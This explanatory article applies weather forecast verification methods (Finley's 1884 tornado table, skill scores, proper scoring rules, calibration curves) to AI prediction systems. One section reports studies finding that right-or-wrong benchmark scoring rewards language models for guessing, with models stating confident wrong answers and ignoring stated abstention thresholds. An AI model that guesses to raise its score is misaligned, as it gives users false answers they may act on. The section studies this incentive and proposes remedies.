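# Judging accuracy claims for AI prediction systems with weather forecast verification methods

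## Why a high accuracy figure can mean little

Forecast verification is the practice of judging forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, since they issue forecasts in large numbers and learn the outcomes within hours or days. The methods also work for any other system whose predictions people can check, including AI systems. Accuracy, or percent correct, is the share of predictions that turned out right, with every kind of case counted equally. One of the field's oldest results is that a forecaster who knows nothing can have very high accuracy, and the standard example dates from 1884.

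### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he studied surface weather maps and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for a period of eight hours. He published three months of results that July. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode and the arguments it set off, pooled them into one two-by-two table:

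| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct "no" forecasts) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6%. He published such percentages by district and month without comment.

In August, a correspondent signing only as "G." wrote in a letter in *Science* that an "ignoramus" could predict no tornadoes for a whole season and average 95%. Ebert and Milne (2022) quote the letter in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* and call the effect by its modern name, the accuracy paradox. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the case in full in September. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, a base rate (the frequency of the event in the cases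 being scored) of 1.8%. Anyone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, "without any study of the meteorological record", as Gilbert put it (quoted in Halbert, 2021, in *Library Series*).

Counting errors makes the difference clearer. Finley made 95, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 were correct and 72 were false alarms, for which "no tornado" would have been the correct forecast.

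The problem is worse when the forecaster tries to maximize accuracy. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, worked out what would have happened had Finley used coin flips to withdraw about half of his tornado warnings. He would have had 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct "no" forecasts, and his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%.

Two details in the record make Finley's results look less poor. He noted that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported. The pooled figure also combines forecasts of very uneven quality. In March, 6 of his 43 warnings came true. Among the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of 10 did, and he beat a constant forecast of "no tornado" even on accuracy, by 98.6% to 97.5%, though ten warnings is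 a small sample.

### Other scores from the same four counts

*Forecast verification*, the reference site of JWGFVR, an international working group on verification research, lists more than a dozen scores for yes/no forecasts, but five are enough here.

Finley warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 0.55. No tornado followed 72 of his 100 warnings, a false alarm ratio of 0.72. The threat score leaves out the correct "no" forecasts and divides the hits by all the cases with a warning, a tornado or both, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.23.

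Gilbert proposed the threat score in his reply, along with a corrected version that first subtracts the hits a forecaster could expect from issuing the same number of warnings at random. Finley could expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8, hits by chance, so the correction only lowers his score from 0.23 to 0.22.

The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce replied in *Science* that November with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce supposed that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction *i* of the forecasts and an ignorant one had made the rest at random, saying "tornado" with probability *g*. He took *i* as the measure of success. Warnings then precede a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*g* of the tornadoes and also go out in a share (1 − *i*)*g* of the cases without one. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *i*, so the Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm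 rate. The false alarm rate is the share of tornado-free cases that drew a warning (72 / 2,752, or 0.026), and readers easily confuse it with the false alarm ratio. Finley's score is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52.

The Heidke score adjusts percent correct for the forecasts that would be right by chance. If 100 warnings were scattered at random over Finley's 2,803 cases, 2,655.6 of the forecasts would be right on average. Finley got 2,708 right, so his score is (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6), or 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived this score in 1888, almost forty years before Heidke. He held that averaging two such different kinds of forecast was worthless to begin with, and that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

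The table below sets Finley beside the coin-flipper and the ignoramus.

| Score | Finley | Half the warnings withdrawn at random | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Hit rate | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0 |
| False alarm ratio (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.73 | undefined |
| Threat score | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0 |

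Accuracy ranks the three in the opposite order from the threat, Peirce and Heidke scores.

AI papers mostly use other fields' names for these quantities. The hit rate is "recall" in information retrieval and "sensitivity" in medicine, and one minus the false alarm ratio is "precision". The Peirce score is Youden's index, and the Heidke score is Cohen's kappa. Research on language processing relies heavily on F1, which is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the misses and the false alarms. Finley's F1 would be 0.37. Ebert and Milne object that a forecaster without skill has no fixed F1 or threat score. Random warnings score differently from one data set to the next, so a reader who sees only an F1 of 0.37 cannot tell whether the system beat chance.

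### Accuracy, skill and the reference forecast

Accuracy is the degree to which forecasts match outcomes. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, meaning the simple forecast that a system must beat. Forecasts for a place where the weather hardly changes will be accurate whoever makes them, and skill is the attempt to allow for that. The general formula is:

skill score = (score of the forecasts − score of the reference) / (score of a perfect forecast − score of the reference)

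A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who does no better than the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. With the count of correct forecasts as the score and "always no" as the reference, Finley's result is:

(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44 / 51 ≈ −0.86

Meteorologists mostly use three reference forecasts. Climatology always gives the long-run frequency or average for the place and season, which amounts to "always no" for a yes-or-no forecast of a rare event. Persistence uses today's weather as the forecast for tomorrow. Chance uses the same number of warnings as the forecaster issued but assigns them at random. JWGFVR advises that chance is usually the wrong choice in meteorology and that climatology or persistence may be better.

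A skill figure means almost nothing unless its author names the reference. The Heidke score uses this same formula and the same count of correct forecasts, but replaces "always no" with chance as the reference. That change raises Finley's skill from −0.86 to +0.36. Finley made 95 errors, fewer than the 147 or so expected from random warnings but more than the 51 he would have made by never issuing a warning.

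H. H. Clayton, who verified forecasts at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, gave the best early argument for the harder reference. He wrote in 1889 that everyone ought to know the climate of the place they live in, so forecasts are valuable only where they succeed more often than statements of well-known climatic facts. He also wanted those facts to come from records made before the test period. Murphy agrees, because a reference built from the test period already reflects how stormy the season turned out to be, and a forecaster who predicted that gets no credit for it.

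Skill scores have problems too. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) notes that the perfect score in the denominator is often unattainable. Nobody can observe the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so a skill of 0.4 does not mean that the forecaster achieved 40% of what was possible. The ratio is also biased in small samples. If two systems are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the true skill of one against the other is 0. But the expected skill computed from the mean squared error of *N* forecasts is −2 / (*N* − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two scores, but for rare events that difference can look small even when one system makes many more errors. Finley's accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points below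 that of "always no", with nearly twice as many errors.

### Why the same forecasts have negative and positive skill

Finley's score of −0.86 and his Peirce score of +0.52 come from the same four counts. Stephenson puts the standard error of the Peirce score at 0.069, so the score is more than seven standard errors above zero and luck does not explain it.

The two scores penalize false alarms differently. The skill score against "always no" simplifies to (hits − false alarms) / tornadoes, here (28 − 72) / 51. Each false alarm cancels one hit, so the score is positive only if more than half of the warnings come true. In the Peirce score, a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752. It takes 54 false alarms to cancel one hit, so the score is positive if warnings come true more often than the base rate of 1.8%. Finley's warnings came true 28% of the time, which gives him a negative score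 against "always no" and a positive Peirce score.

Finley issued about 2.6 false alarms for every hit. Someone who would accept three false alarms for each correct tornado warning should therefore prefer his forecasts to no warnings, but someone who would accept only two should not. Which of them is right depends on the burden a warning imposes and what people can do with it, and the table doesn't show either. Choosing a score therefore involves a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable for each hit.

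Ebert and Milne take Peirce's side for rare and severe events. Of the skill scores in the literature, they argue, only Peirce's is adequate there, partly because a miss counts for more than a false alarm when events are rare, and with tornadoes or avalanches a miss usually is worse. They compare two invented sets of forecasts, each with six errors and an accuracy of 98.8%. The set with one miss and five false alarms gets a Peirce score of 0.82, the set with five misses and one false alarm gets 0.50, and the Heidke score is 0.62 for both. (The first set contains six events and the second ten, so these are not two forecasters facing the same days.)

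Stephenson regards the same property as a weakness because once the correct "no" forecasts run into the thousands, false alarms hardly affect the score. JWGFVR makes much the same point, and the concern is fair. Suppose Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught 12 more tornadoes with them. His Peirce score would have risen to 0.58, even though 93% of his warnings would have been false and his accuracy would have dropped to 80%. In the Peirce score, one more hit offsets 54 false alarms. That ratio comes from how rare tornadoes were that spring, not from an estimate of the damage a tornado does or the disruption of sheltering from one that never comes.

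The climatologist Wladimir Köppen concluded in 1893 that no single number could express a forecast's worth in a way that was beyond criticism. He preferred to compare the outcomes that followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Finley could clearly tell dangerous conditions from safe ones, but his 96.6% accuracy doesn't show this, because always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored higher. Stephenson distinguishes this kind of skill from value, which depends on the costs a particular user faces. Finley's table contains no costs, so it can't show whether his forecasts would have been useful to a farmer in Kansas.

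### Four sorts of AI claim

Developers and researchers make accuracy claims for four main sorts of AI system, and each has its own equivalent of "always no".

AI weather models forecast temperature, wind, rain and storms. Climatology and persistence are easy references for them to beat, while the physics-based models that weather services run are harder. Event forecasters, many of them language models, give probabilities for questions such as who will win an election. Their references are the base rate and, where one exists, a market price. Judging them requires scores designed for probabilities and a check of calibration, which is whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. On question-answering benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, a system can gain points by guessing or by always choosing the most common answer.

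Risk predictors and detectors most closely resemble Finley's tornado forecasts because they look for rare events, such as illness in a few patients or fraud in a few transactions. If the event occurs in 1.8% of cases, a detector that never flags anything is 98.2% accurate.

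## What the mathematics of scoring rules proves

Finley could answer only yes or no, but weather services and many AI forecasters now state probabilities. A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. Rain after a 70% forecast is compatible with a true chance of 60% or 90%. Evaluators therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty, and average the penalties over many forecasts. Under some of these formulas, forecasters can lower their expected penalty by stating a probability they don't believe, and simple algebra can identify which formulas have this flaw.

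### Why absolute error rewards exaggeration

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest forecaster therefore loses 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If the forecaster states 100% instead, the loss is 0 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, so the expected loss falls to 0.30.

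The Brier score squares the distance, which makes the honest forecast the better one. Stating 70% now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while the expected loss for stating 100% is still 0.30. The table gives the expected loss for four statements this forecaster might make. Its last column shows the logarithmic score, discussed below.

| Stated probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
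|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute error lacks propriety. Dodson and Dutta (2025) give the standard definition in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*. Let Q be what the forecaster believes. A score is proper if, when outcomes follow Q, reporting any other forecast never has a lower expected loss than reporting Q. It is strictly proper if reporting any other forecast always has a higher expected loss.

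The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Write *q* for the believed probability and *p* for the stated one. The expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

If an event has probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is 0 when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term is the loss that even an ideal forecaster expects. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.018 for an event as rare as Finley's tornadoes. A Brier score of 0.02 would therefore be unimpressive for tornadoes, while 0.20 would be good on questions that everyone else saw as coin flips. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable without a reference forecast for each set.

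For absolute error, the same calculation gives *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), a straight line in *p*. The lowest point of a straight line is at one end, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 51% gets the lowest expected error by stating 100%.

Percent correct is proper but not strictly proper. If evaluators count any probability above 50% as a "yes", forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. But a forecaster who believes 51% can report 99% without lowering it, because the two forecasts always get the same score.

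### What the Brier and logarithmic scores punish

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* increases their expected loss by *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 only when *p* = *q*.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident errors. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen loses 0.98 on the Brier score, and one who gives it 100% loses 1. On the logarithmic score, the losses are 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. A single wrong forecast at 100% makes a forecaster's average loss infinite, no matter how good the other forecasts are, so evaluators often limit stated probabilities to a range just inside 0 and 1.

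The difference matters for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This tenfold understatement raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, but raises the expected logarithmic score by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. The Brier score is therefore an unreliable way to distinguish a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both averages over the people who might use a forecast. Each user is assumed to act when the stated probability exceeds some threshold *t*. For example, a person who accepts three false alarms for each correct tornado warning has a threshold of 25%. The penalty is *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average penalty is half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is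 largest near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score instead. Other weights produce other proper scores, a result that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits to Schervish (1989).

Someone must still weigh false alarms against misses, as in the choice between Finley's scores, but a proper score lets forecasters leave that judgment to users. JWGFVR notes that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified where misses have serious consequences, as with fog at airports, and that scores based on squared errors penalize this heavily. Forecasters who give honest probabilities don't need to overforecast, because the airport can choose to act when the probability of fog is only 5%.

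### Scoring a whole distribution

Rainfall, temperature and wind are quantities, and a forecaster may give a full distribution for them, often as an ensemble (a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread expresses uncertainty). The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, treats such a forecast as a long series of yes/no questions: will there be at most 1 mm of rain, at most 2 mm, and so on? It adds up the Brier scores over every possible threshold *z*:

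CRPS = ∫ (F(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

Here F(*z*) is the forecast probability that at most *z* falls, *y* is the amount that fell, and the bracketed term is 1 when *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who reports the probabilities they believe minimizes the expected Brier score at each threshold, and so minimizes the sum.

If an ensemble has two equally likely members, 4 mm and 12 mm, and 11 mm of rain falls, the forecast probability is 0.5 at every threshold between 4 and 12 mm. That is off by 0.5 whether or not the rainfall exceeds the threshold, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 8 = 2 mm. A single forecast of 8 mm, the average of the members, would score 3 mm, because the CRPS of a single value equals its absolute error. If exactly 8 mm had fallen, the single forecast would have scored 0 and the ensemble still 2 mm. The CRPS thus penalizes needless spread as well as misplaced confidence. It also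 penalizes a far miss more than a near one, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the observed value.

Ordinary days dominate the unweighted CRPS, which is a problem for anyone interested in floods. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the term at each threshold by a weight *w*(*z*). With a weight of 1 above 50 mm and 0 below, only the part of the forecast that concerns heavy rain counts. A weighted sum of proper scores is still proper as long as no weight is negative. However, the score with these weights is not strictly proper, because a forecaster can redistribute probability among amounts below 50 mm without changing it.

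Scoring only the days on which more than 50 mm fell is not proper. It discards every possible false alarm, so a forecaster who predicts a deluge every day will score very well. The weights in a proper score may depend on the threshold but not on what happened.

### Matching a single number to its target

Many systems issue one number instead of a distribution, and the right number depends on the score used to judge it. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) gives an example from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. A forecaster expects showers, with a 35% chance of no rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The mean of this distribution is 2.9 mm, the median is 2.5 mm and the 90th percentile is 7.0 mm, and each is an honest summary of what the forecaster believes.

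The expected squared error of a forecast *x* is (*x* − mean)² plus the variance, so the mean minimizes it. Raising *x* slightly reduces the absolute error if the outcome lies above *x* and increases it by the same amount if the outcome lies below. Raising *x* therefore lowers the expected absolute error until half the probability is on each side, so the median minimizes it. If absolute error is weighted nine times as heavily when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, the best forecast is the 90th percentile.

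This also explains why absolute error is a poor score for a 70% forecast of rain. If rain is coded as 1 and no rain as 0, the probability of rain is the mean outcome, but the median outcome is 1 whenever rain is more likely than not. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected score by stating 100%.

If two systems have identical knowledge but one forecasts 2.9 mm and the other 2.5 mm, their ranking reverses when the evaluator switches from squared to absolute error. Where it rains on fewer than half of days and no one can predict which days, a system that never forecasts rain gets the best absolute error. To get a meaningful ranking, an evaluator has to name the target beforehand and use a score that the target minimizes, which statisticians call a consistent score.

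Taggart and Loveday argue that rainfall forecasts should target the mean because means, unlike medians, add up. The mean forecasts for each hour sum to the mean for the day, and those for each part of a river catchment sum to the mean for the whole. A few extreme storms can dominate the average squared error, but Taggart and Loveday construct other scores that the mean also minimizes and that are less sensitive to large errors.

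Researchers in AI weather forecasting have paid little attention to whether the score matches the target. Dodson and Dutta reviewed the papers on eight leading models from 2022 to 2024 and found that every paper used root mean squared error, which they attribute mainly to its being easy to compute. Root mean squared error evaluates each system as a forecaster of the mean, and models trained on it tend to produce overly smooth weather maps.

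### Equitability and its conflict with propriety

Meteorologists have often wanted a further property, which Gandin and Murphy named equitability in 1992. A score is equitable if all constant forecasts have the same expected score when outcomes follow climatology. Accuracy is not equitable, since on Finley's cases "always no" gets 98.2% and "always yes" gets 1.8%. Both get a Peirce score of 0. Gandin and Murphy noted that the Peirce score and its equivalents are the only equitable scores for yes/no forecasts.

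A score for probability forecasts cannot be both equitable and strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster knows only an event's base rate. The honest forecast is then the base rate, which a strictly proper score must rank above every other constant forecast, while an equitable score must rank all constant forecasts equally. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in 2008 that, for yes/no events, even a score that is proper but not strictly proper cannot be equitable if it varies smoothly enough with the stated probability.

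Taggart and Loveday remove the conflict by dropping the smoothness condition. In their yes/no score, where *b* is the base rate, a forecaster who states a probability above *b* loses *b* if the event does not happen, and one who states *b* or less loses 1 − *b* if it does. The loss is otherwise zero. Every constant forecast therefore has an expected loss of *b*(1 − *b*), which makes the score equitable. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects to lose *b*(1 − *q*) by stating more than *b* and *q*(1 − *b*) by stating *b* or less. The first loss is smaller exactly when *q* exceeds *b*, so stating *q* always minimizes expected loss, though other forecasts can do equally well.

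However, the new score is in effect the Peirce score with every probability above the base rate counted as a warning. It depends only on which side of the base rate a forecast falls. With Finley's base rate of 1.8%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% can state 99% without expecting a worse score. A miss is also penalized about 54 times as heavily as a false alarm, as in the Peirce score.

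Their version for whole distributions has the same weakness. Suppose all distributions are normal, and the climate at some place has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, while a forecaster's actual belief has a mean of 28 degrees and a standard deviation of 4. Their theorem implies that stating a mean of 32 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 gives the same expected score as stating that belief. Both forecasts, like the climate, give a 9% chance of temperatures above 33.3 degrees, and the score depends on almost nothing else about them.

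Equitable scores can also distort single-valued forecasts. Taggart and Loveday moved the shower system from their example across nine places whose chance of rain on an ordinary day ranged from 10% to 90%. The forecaster's belief about the rainfall was the same everywhere, so its mean stayed at 2.9 mm. Under an equitable score, the best forecast in the driest place was 11.6 mm, an amount the forecaster thought had less than a 2.5% chance of being exceeded. In the wettest place, the best forecast was 0 mm, even though the forecaster thought there was a 65% chance of rain.

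SEEPS, an equitable score widely used to test rain forecasts from physics-based and AI models, sorts rain into dry, light and heavy according to the local climate. It favors forecasts of "heavy" in drier places and "dry" in wetter ones, so a model could do better on SEEPS by predicting rain too often in deserts and too rarely in rainforests.

Supporters of equitability argue that other scores push forecasters toward the most common category, so they rarely predict anything unusual. Taggart and Loveday tested this with simulated forecasters who knew the exact odds, and found that equitable scores would distort the forecasts more. When most of the variation was unpredictable, the outcomes had a standard deviation of 3 and the mean forecasts had one of 1.3, so the mean forecasts did vary too little. But by their formula, the forecasts that an equitable score rewards would have had a standard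 deviation of 12.7.

Equitability is useful for comparing yes/no warnings, because a forecaster who issues the same warning every day earns no credit. It is a poor reason to choose a score for forecasts of probabilities or rainfall amounts, because some constant forecasts are better than others, and a skill score against the base rate already reflects this.

### Why marking answers right or wrong rewards guessing

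Most question-answering benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this scoring, abstaining never gives a higher expected score than guessing. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper also reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

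Right-or-wrong marking sets the user's threshold at 0, which is correct for someone to whom a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. For most people who ask about a drug dose, a wrong answer does more harm. Yet Kalai and colleagues found right-or-wrong marking in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

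*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy places it below o4-mini.

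In a further test, four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This simple safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would have rejected it.

The proof establishes an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how many of language models' false statements result from that incentive rather than from gaps in training data or miscalculation. Better models won't entirely eliminate the problem, because some questions have no findable answer and guessing at those will still earn points.

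### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected value of answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

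Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, but stating the penalty in the question is new. Kalai and colleagues call such a question "open rubric". When the penalty is stated, one model can in principle do best at every threshold. Otherwise, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and cautious and bold models will win on different benchmarks for no good reason.

A score at one threshold is proper but not strictly proper, for the same reason as Taggart and Loveday's yes/no score. At a threshold of 0.75, it cannot distinguish a model that is 76% sure from one that is 99% sure. Repeating the questions at many thresholds would show the difference, and so would asking the model for a probability and scoring it with the Brier score.

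Tests from 2026 suggest that models follow stated thresholds poorly. Moon put 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstained. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

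In another test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. A benchmark that reports only how often a model abstains would not show whether it follows the threshold.

Larger models do somewhat better. The four in Kalai's case study abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also describes RiskEval, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues in which abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty grew. *UtilityBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, also measures how useful language models are when some errors are worse than others.

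### Five proper scores as training rewards

Developers also use scores to train models, and a model can then learn whatever the score rewards. In theory, training with any strictly proper score should teach a model to report honest probabilities, because they are optimal under every such score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds in practice.

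Five copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, were trained on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win a runoff election. Only the reward differed between the copies. For each question, each copy was given only articles published before the forecast date and produced eight forecasts. Each forecast earned a reward based on the known outcome, and training made the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts more likely.

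Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The other two rewards, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), average over users' thresholds as described above. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 50%.

They then tested all the models on 965 held-out questions. The event happened in 28.5% of these, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204. A constant forecast of 27.0%, the base rate in the training questions, would also have scored 0.204, and a forecaster could have known that rate in advance. The skill column in the table compares each model with this 0.204 baseline. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen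 event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event.

| Training reward | Brier score | Skill against base rate | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 9% | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 19% | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 18% | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 18% | 0.045 | 0.737 |
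| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15% | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with the Brier reward lowered the Brier score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031), which roughly doubled the model's skill, from 9% to 19%. Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model achieves part of that gain, with a Brier score of 0.1788, or 12% skill.

Calibration differed more than overall skill did. The copy trained on Beta(8,8) had more than twice the calibration error of the one trained on the logarithmic score, probably because Beta(8,8) gives little reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one, and many of these questions had low probabilities. Honest forecasts maximize the expected reward under all five rules, but a model that learns from a limited number of examples will learn most where its reward changes fastest.

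The ranking at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each. The models trained on the logarithmic score averaged 0.1651 on the Brier score, slightly better than the 0.1662 averaged by those trained on the Brier score. Their average calibration error was also lower, at 0.043 against 0.066, though the worst of the three had a larger error than the best of the Brier-trained models.

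## Calibration curves and what they show about stated confidence

Each calibration error that Turtel and colleagues reported reduces thousands of forecasts to one number. That number doesn't show whether a model's probabilities were too high or too low, or on which part of the scale. A calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, shows both.

### Building and reading the curve

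An evaluator starts with a set of probability forecasts whose outcomes are known, and then takes four steps:

1. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. If the forecaster uses only a few values, each value is a group. Otherwise, divide the scale into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each group, calculate the average stated probability and the observed frequency, meaning the share of cases in which the event happened.
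3. Plot observed frequency (vertical axis) against stated probability (horizontal axis), and add the diagonal on which the two are equal.
4. Show how many forecasts each group contains, usually as a small histogram below the curve.

Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain on 50 days and a 20% chance on another 50:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
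| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Both points lie below the diagonal, which means the forecaster overstated the chance of rain, by 10 percentage points at each end of the scale. The forecasts average 50%, but it rained on only 40% of the days, and this difference is called bias. Points above the diagonal would mean the forecaster had understated the chance of rain.

Overconfidence makes the curve too flat. If it rains on 70% of the days given a 90% chance of rain and on 30% of the days given a 10% chance, the forecasts are too extreme in both directions, though they may have no overall bias. Underconfidence makes the curve too steep, as when it rains on 90% of the days given a 70% chance and on 10% of the days given a 30% chance.

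Researchers who test language models use "overconfident" in a different sense. They usually ask a model to answer a question and state the probability that its answer is right. The event being forecast is "the answer is right", and its base rate is the model's accuracy. They call a model overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, which a meteorologist would call a bias.

The counts in the fourth step matter because a point based on three forecasts can be far from the diagonal by luck. They also show sharpness, the tendency to state probabilities near 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so someone who says 0% or 100% at random is perfectly sharp.

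### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score contains the information in the calibration curve. If a group of forecasts all state the probability *f*, and the event occurs with frequency *o* in that group, their average squared error is (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). This follows from the identity that proved the Brier score proper, with *o* in place of the believed probability. The first term, averaged over all forecasts, is called reliability. It measures how far the points on the curve lie from the diagonal, so lower is better.

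The second term is the uncertainty left within the groups. Let *b* be the base rate in the whole set. The group frequencies average *b*, and the average of their squares is *b*² plus their variance around *b*. The average of *o*(1 − *o*) is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus that variance. Murphy called the variance resolution, since it measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The full split, with *N* forecasts in all, is:

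Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *o*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

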